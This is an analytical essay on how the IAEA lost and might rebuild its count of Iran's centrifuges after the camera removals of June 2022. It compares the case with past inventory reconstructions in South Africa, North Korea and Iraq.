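Iran had avoided censure in September 2021 by making a late concession on cameras. On 8 June 2022 the board passed a resolution sponsored by the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom by 30 votes to 2, with Russia and China against and three countries abstaining. The resolution expressed "profound concern" and called on Iran to meet its legal obligations urgently. The sponsors had some reason to think that pressure could work, because Iran had let inspectors take samples at two of the places under investigation after the board's previous censure, in June 2020. This time Iran instead cut the monitoring that it regarded as optional. As Davenport pointed out, the cut did not affect the uranium investigation but made it harder to restore the nuclear deal.

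Before the board voted, Iran first disconnected cameras on the IAEA's enrichment monitors, according to the Arms Control Association. The same day, it wrote to the IAEA that the cameras and two other instruments that went beyond its safeguards agreement "will be removed", and asked the agency to arrange for inspectors to be present.

### What inspectors took down

IAEA inspectors took down the 27 cameras at Iran's request between 9 and 11 June, though many accounts describe Iran as removing or disconnecting them. The inspectors stored the equipment and its data in Iran, at each location, under IAEA seals, as agreed with the AEOI (IAEA).

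At Karaj, Iran had taken down the cameras itself, and one storage medium was missing. In June 2022, inspectors handled the equipment and sealed the data on the spot, so no recordings should have been lost or altered during the removal. The IAEA still could not tell whether the recordings were complete, because it had not viewed any of them.

The removal ended several kinds of monitoring at once. The table follows the dates in the IAEA's report of September 2022.

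| Equipment | What it monitored | Removed in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in component workshops | Manufacture of rotor tubes and bellows | Esfahan on 9 June; Natanz by 11 June |
| Cameras at test sites | Mechanical testing of centrifuges | Tehran Research Centre on 9 June; any others by 11 June |
| Cameras on stored centrifuges | Machines in storage, including spare IR-1s | 10 June |
| Cameras on uranium ore concentrate | Production of the raw material for enrichment | 11 June |
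| On-line enrichment monitor at the Fuel Enrichment Plant | Enrichment level of the uranium gas | 10 June |
| Flow meter at the Khondab plant | Production of heavy water, which some reactors use | 11 June |

The IAEA wrote that it had removed cameras from two component workshops at Esfahan, although its spring reports had described only one new workshop there. It did not say what the other one made.

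About 40 cameras stayed because the safeguards agreement covers them (World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). Inspectors could still count the cascades in the enrichment plants, but they could no longer follow a centrifuge from the workshop to the hall.

Iran played down the change. In a statement on 8 June, carried by SpaceWar, the AEOI claimed that more than 80 per cent of the IAEA's cameras operated under the safeguards agreement and would continue as before. Grossi said "40 something" cameras were left after 27 were removed, so the share that remained was between 60 and 64 per cent. The AEOI may have counted differently, but it did not publish its numbers.

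### Grossi's limit of three to four weeks

Grossi reported to the board on 9 June that if the existing data stayed under seal and the IAEA could put its equipment back after "no more than three to four weeks", it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the recordings it already had. A longer break would require much stricter inspection measures.

He went further when he spoke to reporters that day, saying it would be "a fatal blow" to the JCPOA if the limit passed. *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, a partial transcript published by the United States Institute of Peace, gives his reasoning. The IAEA would have to tell the parties how many centrifuges Iran had before they could agree how many it should give up. Without the baseline, he said, the number would be "anybody's guess".

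But the count was already incomplete after the losses at Karaj. In the same report, Grossi wrote that removing the cameras had made it impossible to be fully confident that Iran would declare every centrifuge it had made since February 2021. The IAEA could hope only to keep, for a few more weeks, a record recent enough to expose a declaration that was badly wrong.

A reporter asked why the IAEA could not simply set a new baseline later. Grossi answered that the limit existed "because we know the production capacities". The agency also knew the systems and the facilities, so it could make projections, and beyond a certain point his experts "cannot really know". He gave no figures, but the method he described amounts to a ceiling:

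largest possible unrecorded output = weekly capacity × weeks without cameras

At the reported Karaj pace of 11 to 15 machines a week, one workshop would make parts for roughly 44 to 60 centrifuges in four weeks. Two would make parts for 88 to 120, which is less than one cascade. In 14 to 18 weeks, two workshops could have made parts for about 400 IR-6 machines, enough to match the output of the IR-1s that the deal left at the main plant, if Iran's claim about the IR-6 is right. On these assumptions a limit of three to four weeks is cautious, but an inspector would want some margin, particularly because Iran may have made other parts at Karaj without cameras in 2021.

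The calculation depends on knowing the workshops' capacity, and Grossi sounded more confident about that than the evidence allowed. The IAEA had not seen a day's output from either new workshop. It could estimate their capacity from the type and number of machines that inspectors saw when they installed the cameras, but it could not check the estimate against a recording. Such a projection also leaves out any winding machine that Iran never declared, or that it bought after the cameras were removed.

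Four weeks without cameras could be fatal in 2022, even though Karaj had gone six months without them, because the 2021 gap affected only one workshop. Cameras elsewhere were still filming the stores and test sites that finished machines might pass through, and the IAEA could hope to compare those recordings with Iran's figures one day. In June 2022, all of those cameras stopped within three days.

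Even so, it is hard to see why the fifth week should differ sharply from the fourth. The three-month servicing limit had a physical cause, but this deadline was one point in a gradual decline. Grossi described it that way on CNN on 12 June, in an interview that USIP (2022) transcribed. He said that the longer the lapse, the harder it would be to establish a baseline, and that after six months the IAEA would need an ad hoc system of new declarations, record checks and visits. He probably also chose a short deadline to push Iran and the United States towards a settlement while one still seemed possible. The period ended between 30 June and 9 July, depending on how one counts. The talks continued without a result, and by September the IAEA had still not reinstalled any of the equipment.

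### Iran's case for ending the measures

Iran maintained that it had never been obliged to allow the monitoring it stopped. The AEOI complained that the IAEA had treated cooperation offered out of goodwill as a duty (IRNA's *Iran Stops IAEA’s Beyond Safeguards Cameras* (2022)). Iran's parliament had passed the law behind the February 2021 cuts in monitoring in December 2020, to press the United States to lift its sanctions.

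Majid Takht Ravanchi, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, set out the fuller argument on 30 June, in the UN Security Council's *9085th meeting* (2022). He said Iran had accepted limits and monitoring in return for sanctions relief. After the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions, Iran kept its commitments for another year, as the IAEA confirmed 15 times, but the European parties did not make up for its losses as they had promised. In May 2019 Iran therefore began to suspend its commitments, citing paragraphs 26 and 36 of the JCPOA. Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 gives any participant a similar right if the deal's dispute procedure fails to settle a serious complaint. Takht Ravanchi called Iran's steps "remedial measures" and promised that Iran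 would reverse them all immediately once the others had met their obligations.

Iran was largely right about the legal status of the cameras, since only the JCPOA provided for them. Its political argument also had support. China's ambassador called the American withdrawal the root cause of the crisis, and the European Union's envoy, Olof Skoog, recognised that the sanctions had done Iran serious economic harm, which the EU deeply regretted.

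The argument is weaker as an explanation of why Iran acted on 8 June. American sanctions had been in force since 2018, and Iran had let the cameras run for more than a year after the law of December 2020 took effect. The board's vote was new, and Takht Ravanchi himself presented the removal as a result of it. But the vote concerned the safeguards agreement, which Iran said it was still observing, so Iran was responding to a complaint about that agreement by withdrawing from a separate set of obligations.

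The promise to reverse everything is also weaker for monitoring than for enrichment. Iran can unplug a cascade or ship uranium abroad, as it did in 2015 and 2016, and inspectors can confirm it. If Iran lets the cameras back in, they will record only from that day on, and no later concession can supply footage of the months they were gone. Skoog made a similar point when he told the Council that the cameras mattered precisely for the time when the parties restored the deal. Takht Ravanchi gave his own example of irreversible harm, the suffering of Iranian patients who could not get medicines because of sanctions.

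The American and British replies dealt mostly with the negotiations. Both governments said that a text had been ready since March and that Iran was holding it up with demands outside the JCPOA. Iran wanted guarantees that Washington would not leave again. Asked about Iran's argument on CNN, Grossi said it might have been valid "a year ago when there was no process to try to revive the deal". His dates were wrong, since the Vienna talks had begun 14 months earlier, in April 2021. He made a better point when he said that Iran was destroying information it would need to prove its compliance while both sides were still negotiating a return to the deal.

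In December 2021 inspectors sealed a flow-forming machine that Iran had used to make centrifuge parts, so for eight months the IAEA could be confident that it was idle. They removed the seals on 29 August 2022 at Iran's request. In April they had installed cameras at Natanz before unsealing the machines there, but in August they installed none because the IAEA had no right to monitor the workshops. The IAEA therefore has no record of any tubes that Iran has since made on that machine.

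## What the IAEA said it would take to rebuild the count, September to November 2022

On 7 September 2022, nine days after its inspectors unsealed the flow-forming machine, the IAEA told its board how it would try to rebuild the count of Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors would test the recordings that Iran held under seal, obtain all of Iran's records of the work and apply extra inspection measures. On 10 November the IAEA gave the board a fuller plan, which added comparing the recordings with declarations from Iran. Both times, the IAEA assumed that Iran would first resume all its commitments under the JCPOA.

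Neither report set a timetable or listed the records that Iran would have to produce. In June, the IAEA had thought it might still be able to judge Iran's declarations if the cameras returned within three to four weeks. By September the cameras had been gone for more than 12 weeks, and the agency wrote that "considerable challenges would remain" even if Iran provided every record and the recordings proved complete and accurate.

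### Three kinds of gap

By 10 November the IAEA had not seen any of Iran's centrifuge production for about 20 and a half months. Cameras had been running for most of that time, so how much inspectors could recover varied by month and place.

| Gap | Dates | Evidence from the time | What inspectors could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded but unseen | 23 February 2021 to June 2022, except at Karaj during the break there | Recordings in Iran under IAEA seal | Nearly everything, if the recordings are complete and Iran releases them |
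| Unrecorded at Karaj | 23 June to late December 2021, with one of four recordings also missing from about 24 May | Iran's own records; sealed recordings from stores and test sites elsewhere | A range, which the other recordings might narrow |
| Unrecorded everywhere | From 9–11 June 2022 | Iran's own records; inspectors' counts in the enrichment halls; the seals on one flow-forming machine until 29 August | A wider range, which grows every month |

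The end date for the gap at Karaj follows the IAEA (2022) because the agency is a better source on its own cameras than Albright and colleagues, who extend the gap to January 2022.

The Karaj gap lasted about six months. The later gap had lasted about 152 days by 10 November, but it was already worse because the stores and test sites had no cameras either.

### Testing the sealed recordings

In September the IAEA said it would check whether the recordings were comprehensive and accurate. A recording is comprehensive if it covers the whole period and every machine it should, and accurate if it correctly shows what happened. In November the IAEA said it would also check the recordings' integrity, which means that nobody has altered or replaced the data.

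If the recordings passed, inspectors could count the tubes that came off each winding machine and enter them in the ledger as production. This count matters most for the two newest workshops, at Esfahan and Natanz, because the IAEA has never seen any of their output. The recordings would also show how fast each workshop could work. Inspectors need that rate to set an upper limit on what the same machines could have made after the cameras were removed.

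Inspectors can do none of this until Iran releases the data. Iran had said it would do so only once all sides had restored the JCPOA, and the arrangement was loosely worded. In its April report on the new workshop at Natanz, the IAEA (2022) described the terms for the camera data there as "the Agency's understanding".

A small failure of the test would be a gap in the footage from one place, for example because a camera stopped before the overdue service of September 2021. Broken seals or a missing storage medium like the one from Karaj would be more serious, because inspectors would have to ask whether someone had chosen which footage to remove. They could then rely less on the remaining footage from that place.

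Even a perfect set of recordings would take a long time to review. Albright and colleagues called sifting through some 1.5 years of video "an enormous task". The recordings span 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022, which is 472 days, or about 1.3 years. If 27 cameras had run throughout, they would have produced about 12,700 days of video. The real figure is lower, because Karaj had no cameras for half a year and the Esfahan and Natanz workshops got theirs only in 2022. Inspectors would probably start with the component workshops, since video of the stores and test sites mostly helps to check what the workshops made.

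### Iran's declarations and records

Iran would have to supply the declarations it had not made since February 2021, preferably by month, workshop and centrifuge model. The model matters because the IAEA said it could no longer verify whether new tubes and bellows matched the designs described in the JCPOA. Without the model, a declaration of 500 tubes could mean 250 IR-2m machines or 125 IR-1s.

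With both the film and Iran's declaration, inspectors could check one against the other. If the film showed 90 tubes in March 2022 and Iran declared 60, they could ask Iran about the difference, and if both figures were 90, that month's count would be settled.

The IAEA wrote in November that it would confirm the quality of the recordings "by comparing it to the declarations provided by Iran". But the recordings are supposed to test those declarations, and the film stayed in Iran's custody. If Iran could have tampered with the film, agreement between the two would be weak evidence. Inspectors therefore have to check the recordings' integrity first by examining the seals, which they can do without relying on anything Iran has declared.

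The comparison has another weakness, even if the seals are good. Iran knows which months have no film, so it could declare its rotors truthfully for the filmed months and leave some out for the rest. An accurate declaration for March 2022 is therefore poor evidence that the declaration for August 2022 is accurate.

For the months without film, inspectors would depend mainly on records. The IAEA asked for "all related records" without saying which. For a rotor workshop, these might include production logs, stock books for carbon fibre and steel, quality tests, scrap reports and the assembly papers of finished machines. Such records can be hard to fake consistently, because a tube in the production log should also appear in a balance test, and later either in a numbered machine or on a scrap list. To hide the removal of 100 rotors, Iran would have to delete them from all of these documents,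 and one forgotten test sheet could reveal the removal.

However, the records have to exist, and Iran has to hand over the originals. A consistent set written afterwards would pass many of the same checks. Even genuine records from the declared workshops would not reveal an undeclared workshop that kept separate records.

### Extra inspections

Both reports mention additional safeguards measures, including those under the Additional Protocol. By November 2022 Iran had gone more than 20 months without updating its declarations under the protocol, and inspectors had not visited any site in Iran under it.

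The protocol would help most with finding and inspecting production sites. Its standard text requires a state to declare each location where it makes rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges, and to describe the scale of the work. Inspectors can ask to visit those locations and others. If they found an undeclared winding machine, they could ask Iran how long it had been running and what had happened to its output.

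But an inspector who visits the workshop in 2023 sees only what is there then. Iran could already have moved a machine, and Albright and colleagues considered it "fully capable" of moving manufacturing equipment to new undeclared sites. Environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and look for traces of uranium, would not help much either. It can expose a hidden enrichment plant that has been running, but rotors leave no uranium behind until someone feeds uranium gas into them. Inspectors would miss a crate of unused rotors in a warehouse unless they had a reason to look there.

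In September the IAEA had expected difficulties in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water. In its November report it added uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment. Iran had not told the agency since February 2021 how much concentrate it was producing, acquiring or sending to the conversion plant at Esfahan. A secret enrichment plant needs both centrifuges and uranium, so a reliable uranium count could have offset a doubtful count of rotors. The Arms Control Association judged the uncertainty about centrifuges and ore concentrate much more serious than that about heavy water, since Iran had no operating reactor that needed heavy water as a moderator.

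### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, and a "rotor" means a complete rotor for one centrifuge.

Suppose inspectors verified a stock of 1,000 rotors before Iran cut off their access. Iran later releases the camera recordings, which prove complete and show that its workshops made 600 more. After the period they cover, the cameras are down for five months. The inspectors know the machines and have watched them on film, so they can estimate that the workshops could have made at most 1,000 rotors in that time. Iran declares 700 for those months. No rotors have broken.

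| Item | Rotors |
|---|---|
| Verified stock | 1,000 |
| Production on the recordings | 600 |
| Iran's declared production in the five unrecorded months | 700 |
| Stock that inspectors should find | 2,300 |
| Stock that they count | 2,300 |

All four steps have worked. The declared total equals the counted total, the film matches the declarations, and the records for the five months support the figure of 700. But the workshops could have made 1,000 rotors in that time, so Iran could have made 300 more than it declared and sent them elsewhere, and the inspectors would still have found 2,300 on the shelves.

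Three hundred rotors would fill nearly two cascades of 164 machines. Albright and colleagues had by then lowered their estimate of each IR-6's output in a cascade to 3.6 SWU a year. At that rate, 300 IR-6 machines would provide 1,080 SWU a year, about a quarter of the capacity that the JCPOA left at Iran's main plant.

The shortfall that could escape notice follows from a simple formula:

largest possible shortfall = capacity in the unrecorded months − declared production + reported losses that no inspector confirmed

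The last term is zero here, but if Iran reported that 100 rotors had broken in those five months, inspectors would expect to find 2,200, and up to 400 could be missing. That figure is just as sensitive to the capacity estimate. If the workshops could really have made 1,200 rotors, the largest possible shortfall would be 500, even with no losses.

The procedure would still catch some false declarations. If Iran declared 700 rotors but had only 2,250 in stock, 50 would be missing. If it declared 500 and had 2,300 in stock, there would be 200 too many. To hide rotors, Iran would have to leave the same number out of its declaration, its records and its stock. That would take planning, but the unrecorded months give it an opportunity.

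The same arithmetic would leave a gap even if Iran were honest. If its workshops had made only 700 rotors because of power cuts or a steel shortage, it could show inspectors all of them and 300 would still be unaccounted for. The gap would close only if Iran had produced at full capacity and declared all 1,000. Good records might persuade inspectors that 700 was likely, but they could not provide the evidence that a camera would have.

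An undeclared workshop would remove even the limit of 300, because inspectors calculate capacity from the machines they know about. If Iran had run a second set of winding machines somewhere else, their output would be missing from the capacity estimate, the declaration, the records and the stock inspectors count. The account would still balance at 2,300 whether there were 50 hidden rotors or 2,000.

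### What the machines at Natanz could show

The inspectors' one reliable source throughout was their count of centrifuges in the enrichment plants. On 31 August 2022 they found six complete IR-2m cascades at the Fuel Enrichment Plant and four more being installed. On 1 November they found 15 complete ones. *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2022) puts the number of advanced centrifuges added since the previous quarterly report at 1,740, of which 1,566 were IR-2m and the rest IR-4.

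At the pace reported for Karaj in 2021, 11 to 15 machines a week, one workshop would have made parts for 97 to 133 centrifuges in those nine weeks, and two would have made parts for fewer than 270. Iran must therefore have either made most of the 1,740 earlier or made production much faster.

Albright and colleagues could not determine where the new IR-2m machines had come from. Iran might have made them since 2018, perhaps after greatly expanding its production, or taken them from a secret store it had filled before 2016. The institute had long suspected that Iran made 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges before the JCPOA, installed about 1,000 and hid the rest.

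The sealed recordings could help here. If Iran made the machines between February 2021 and June 2022, the workshop film should show thousands of carbon-fibre tubes for them, except any that Iran made at Karaj while the cameras were gone. If the film showed only a few hundred, an older hidden stock would be much more plausible, though Iran could still claim to have made some in the months without film. A hidden stock of that size would also mean that the verified figure from 2016 was wrong from the start, by more than Iran could have added in five months at the Karaj pace.

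The same survey calls the number of IR-6 centrifuges that Iran had made "completely unknown", which is a slight overstatement. Inspectors had counted two IR-6 cascades at Fordow, three at the Fuel Enrichment Plant and one at the pilot plant, about 1,000 machines in total, so Iran had made at least that many. But they had no upper limit, which is the figure that matters if the concern is a secret plant.

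### A new baseline and a restored one

In November 2022, the IAEA wrote that it would be able, "in time", to establish "a new baseline for future verification and monitoring". It distinguished this from knowing what had happened while the cameras were gone.

Inspectors would set a new baseline by counting and numbering every tube, bellows and centrifuge that Iran presented, and putting cameras and seals back on the manufacturing equipment. The ledger could then start again from that day's stock. To restore the old baseline, they would need to account for every rotor Iran had made or lost since February 2021 and arrive at a figure that matched the count. In the invented example, both methods give 2,300. Restoring the old baseline would let inspectors say that Iran had no other rotors from those months, while a new one would let them say only that it had at least 2,300 and that they would detect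 any later change to those.

The IAEA said it could not rule out that activity had become "significantly different" from what it had earlier observed at the declared locations, because nobody had monitored the work continuously since June 2022. In the example, the known workshops might have made 1,000 rotors instead of 700. The IAEA's statement does not cover undeclared workshops, a risk that Albright and colleagues raised along with the risk that Iran would build up a secret stock of advanced machines for later use.

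A new baseline would have had the same weakness as the one from 2016. Inspectors then also counted what Iran showed them, after more than a decade in which it had made parts without cameras, and the parties to the deal accepted the result. A new baseline would also have had the same practical merit, since Iran could not add to a hidden stock at the monitored workshops once the cameras were back. But the stakes were higher by late 2022, because Iran was making advanced models in quantity and had more places to make them.

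The IAEA expected that a new baseline would take "a considerable time" to establish and would still have "a degree of uncertainty", which would grow the longer the situation lasted. Grossi (2022) repeated this warning on 16 November in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The uncertainty grows because undeclared rotors could accumulate. Suppose the workshops can make 200 rotors a month and Iran later declares 140. Each month without cameras then adds 60 rotors to the possible shortfall, which would reach 720 after a year, enough for more than four cascades.

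The procedure for rebuilding the count depended on a deal that no longer looked close. According to the Arms Control Association, the talks had stalled after Iran demanded that the IAEA close its investigation of undeclared uranium. Germany's foreign minister said on 4 November that the agreement was "put on ice", and on 17 November the board passed a second resolution on the investigation, by 26 votes to 2. Money was not the obstacle, since member states had pledged enough to pay for the JCPOA work until late May 2024, although the IAEA had yet to assess what the interruption was costing it.

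The association proposed a smaller step that did not require the whole deal. Iran would voluntarily accept more monitoring, including at sites such as its centrifuge workshops, and the United States would consider limited sanctions relief, such as letting Iran sell a fixed amount of oil each month. New cameras would have kept the gap from growing while the governments argued and let inspectors measure the workshops' production rate directly, though they would not have recovered data from the months already lost.

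### Evidence that could narrow the range

Inspectors might still reduce the largest possible shortfall in the example from 300, even if they could not reach zero. Purchases of materials offer the best chance, because a workshop cannot make more rotors than its materials allow. If inspectors could prove that the example's workshops received only enough carbon fibre for 800 rotors in the five months, the largest possible shortfall would fall to 100, however fast the machines could run. They could repeat the calculation for the steel in the bellows and use the lower limit.

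Bellows might have been a useful place to start rebuilding the count. Albright and colleagues note that Iran has typically used flow-forming machines to make thin-walled steel tubes, which it can form into bellows. One such machine stayed under IAEA seal until 29 August 2022, so inspectors know it made nothing in the first eleven weeks after the cameras came down. They could leave it out of their estimate of Iran's capacity for that period, provided they knew how many other machines Iran had.

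The calculation works only if inspectors know about all the material, and some of Iran's carbon fibre had been outside their surveillance since 2019. Invoices from foreign suppliers, which Iran does not control, could help inspectors account for imported goods. But the IAEA reported that it had attended no meetings that quarter of the Procurement Working Group, the JCPOA body that reviewed nuclear-related sales to Iran, and smuggled goods would not have gone through that body anyway. Purchase records could therefore warn inspectors that Iran had bought more fibre than its declared production needed, but they could hardly prove that it had no more than it declared.

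Production records can instead make one figure within the range more likely than another. If the logs, test sheets and scrap lists all pointed to 700 rotors, and inspectors could match them to the numbers on real tubes, few people would still think 1,000 was as likely, although the upper limit would not change. Whether that is good enough is a political question, and the IAEA did not say how much uncertainty it would accept.

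Neither version of the procedure mentions interviews with staff. Workshop engineers would know how many shifts they worked, when a machine stood idle and whether colleagues or equipment had gone elsewhere. An interviewer could compare their answers with the logs, and several matching accounts of a three-week stoppage would support a low production figure better than a single document could.

But the engineers would work for the organisation under inspection, and might reasonably fear the consequences of talking. Iran had already suspected that the cameras at Karaj helped saboteurs, so it might see a request for private conversations as espionage. Memories of weekly output also fade within months, so interviews would probably add little to a count of 700 or 1,000 rotors. They could be more useful for finding an undeclared workshop, because one engineer who had worked there could give inspectors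 an address.

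## Earlier attempts to rebuild an inventory in South Africa, North Korea and Iraq

In November 2022 the IAEA could not test its plan for Iran, but inspectors had faced a similar task three times in the 1990s, in South Africa, North Korea and Iraq. In each case they arrived after years of unobserved production and had to work out how much the country had made. Their task was harder than the one in Iran because they had no verified starting inventory.

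### South Africa's enriched uranium

When South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, the country had to declare all its nuclear material, including the highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium with at least 20 per cent U-235) that its pilot enrichment plant had made between 1978 and 1989. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete.

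The inspectors drew up a balance of U-235. An enrichment plant sorts the isotopes without creating or destroying any, so

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If South Africa had hidden some HEU, the right-hand side would come out too small.

At first the figures did not balance. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an "apparent discrepancy" at the pilot plant and another at a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power reactors. The team thought that poor bookkeeping might explain both. The pilot plant's managers had measured the enriched product carefully, but they had no formal programme for checking their measurements of depleted uranium, which was worth little. If a hypothetical plant has produced 300 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured share of U-235 puts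 the balance off by 30 kg of U-235, more than the 25 kg of U-235 in HEU that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

Old operating records helped explain the discrepancy. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but South Africa still had many from the mid-1970s. These included registers of feed and product, logs of which parts of the plant were running and, from 1980, the plant's electricity consumption. Inspectors checked the records at random and looked closely at periods when output had changed. They also analysed many samples of the uranium.

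After four more visits and thousands more records, the team had reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy to a size it considered normal for accounts of that age. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), technical reports from the plant described losses specific to its process, such as those from chemical reactions between the gas and the plant's materials. The team also estimated from the records how much HEU the plant could have made, and the estimate was consistent with the declared amount. The IAEA would need an estimate of capacity in Iran too, but in South Africa it had logs of the plant's running and idle periods.

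The work took 22 inspection missions in less than two years. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), current and former officials of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in the agency's bulletin that it had needed extensive cooperation from South Africa, especially on closed plants and historical records.

On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Six months earlier the IAEA had reported no evidence that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. Its inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp. They correctly found no evidence of nuclear testing, as South Africa had never carried out a test there. But it had dug two test shafts at the site, which the 1992 report does not mention.

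The announcement did not change the uranium count because the weapons material was already in the stock that South Africa had declared to the IAEA. South Africa had melted down the cores of six finished bombs and the core for a seventh, and had returned all the HEU to its Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991. Inspectors audited the transfers in 1993 and concluded that everything supplied to the weapons programme had come back.

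Some doubt remained about South Africa's inventory. The IAEA did not publish the size of the discrepancy, and in September 1993 it had not yet investigated the one at the larger plant. South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities. It had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium transferred to the weapons programme, and had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. A small hidden stock of HEU could have fallen within the errors in the old accounts, but the evidence made a large one unlikely.

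### North Korea's plutonium

The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1993) shows that the delegates of North Korea and South Africa spoke one after the other at the agency's General Conference on 23 September 1992. Inspectors had started work in North Korea that spring, and the physical evidence there contradicted the country's declaration.

North Korea had declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon where this had happened, and also sampled the declared plutonium and the waste.

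Plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, then approximately

years since separation = 20.6 × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 0.10 means that someone separated the plutonium about two years before the measurement, and a ratio of 0.16 means about three years. The amount of plutonium does not affect the result, so a trace on a cloth is enough.

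The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A single operation in 1990 would have left plutonium of a single age. The mix of isotopes in the declared plutonium also did not match the mix in the waste, although both should have come from the same fuel. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium that it had not declared.

The samples could show when the work was done, but not how many grams of plutonium had passed through the plant. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites where it suspected that North Korea stored waste, and in February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

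Inspectors could also have measured fuel rods from known positions in the reactor's core to judge whether they were the original load or replacements for fuel that North Korea had secretly removed. But in 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors select and set aside the ones they needed, and the IAEA concluded that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. Outside estimates of the undeclared plutonium went as high as about 10 kg, enough for one or two bombs.

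### The 819 missiles that Iraq imported

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. It set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find them and supervise their destruction. Most of the missiles were Scuds, which Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union and in many cases modified to fly farther. Iraq presented 48 for destruction but secretly kept about two-thirds of its remaining force. In March 1992 it admitted this and said it had since destroyed the hidden missiles itself.

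By October 1997 UNSCOM could account for 817 of the 819 imported missiles, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997). The table shows how UNSCOM accounted for them.

| What happened to the missiles | Declared | Accounted for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
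| War with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | 516 | Iraqi documents; other sources for some launches |
| Tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 | 69 | Iraqi documents; other sources for some launches |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | 93 | Iraqi documents; other sources for nearly all launches |
| Destruction under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
| Secret destruction, July and October 1991 | 85 | 83 | Iraqi documents; engine remains |
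| Total | 819 | 817 | |

UNSCOM's last full account, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), describes the supplier's data on deliveries and serial numbers as "essential". The data gave UNSCOM a total that did not depend on Iraq's word and let inspectors match a piece of scrap to a particular missile. In 1996 and 1997 UNSCOM dug up remains where Iraq said it had destroyed the 85 missiles, and laboratories in France, Russia and the United States helped analyse them. Numbered engine parts accounted for 83 of the missiles.

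The figure of 817 was still less certain than it appears. UNSCOM had physical evidence for 131 missiles. It had supervised the destruction of 48 and identified the other 83 from engine remains. For the remaining 686, or 84 per cent, it relied mainly on Iraqi documents, although Iraq had fired many of those missiles in two wars, when other countries could record the launches.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, later obtained an Iraqi list of all 819 serial numbers, which Iraq had apparently never shown to the UN. The list accounts for 816 missiles and offers explanations for the other three, one of which is that engineers swapped an engine before a test flight in 1990. The group still considered the explanations for two missiles incomplete. It also found signs that Iraq had based its official account on interviews with more than 100 witnesses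 rather than on matching serial numbers. Thirteen years after the 1991 Gulf War, only about two missiles remained in doubt, and a record-keeping error could easily explain both.

### The missiles that Iraq tried to make

In 1987 Iraq began copying the imported missile, and in early 1988 it told its factories to plan for 1,000 copies. Iraq maintained that it had not completed a single operational copy by January 1991, but UNSCOM could never confirm this.

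The inspectors soon gave up trying to account for airframes, because Iraq had obtained them from too many sources and destroyed them in ways that left little to count. They concentrated on engines and guidance instruments, reasoning that if they could account for those, the other gaps would matter less. The JCPOA's negotiators later reasoned similarly when they let Iran make centrifuges without rotors.

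Iraq declared that it had made about 80 combustion chamber and nozzle assemblies, the part of the engine where the fuel burns. It said 54 to 57 had failed inspection, 16 had gone into tests and 7 to 10 were good but unused, and that it had melted down practically all of them. Iraq said the number of rejects was an estimate based on expected production. The melted metal it showed UNSCOM lacked the traces that inspectors expected. Inspectors therefore could not verify how many assemblies Iraq had made or destroyed.

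UNSCOM did have a supplier's records for the turbo pumps, which feed propellant into the engine. The records exposed two false statements by Iraq. Iraq said that one of the 35 pumps had never left the manufacturer, but all 35 had arrived. It also claimed to have used some of the pumps in tests six months before they reached the country. But the records could not show what happened to the pumps after delivery. Iraq said it had melted nearly all of them, but inspectors found traces of only three in the metal.

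In September 1997 UNSCOM excavated Al Alam, a desert site where Iraq said it had blown up and buried nine truckloads of engine parts and production tools. The remains fitted into one 12-ton vehicle and accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components. After the inspectors left, Iraq announced it had secretly dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them. When the melted metal also fell short, Iraq said it had thrown the missing items into rivers. Inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kg of the declared two tonnes there.

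UNSCOM then tried to account for the total weight. Iraq said it had destroyed about 108 tonnes in all, including 77 tonnes that it had melted. As proof, it presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, 12 tonnes more than it claimed to have melted. Only 24 of the ingots showed any sign of missile engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other metal at the time. Even if the weights had matched exactly, inspectors could not have worked out from them how many engines Iraq had made.

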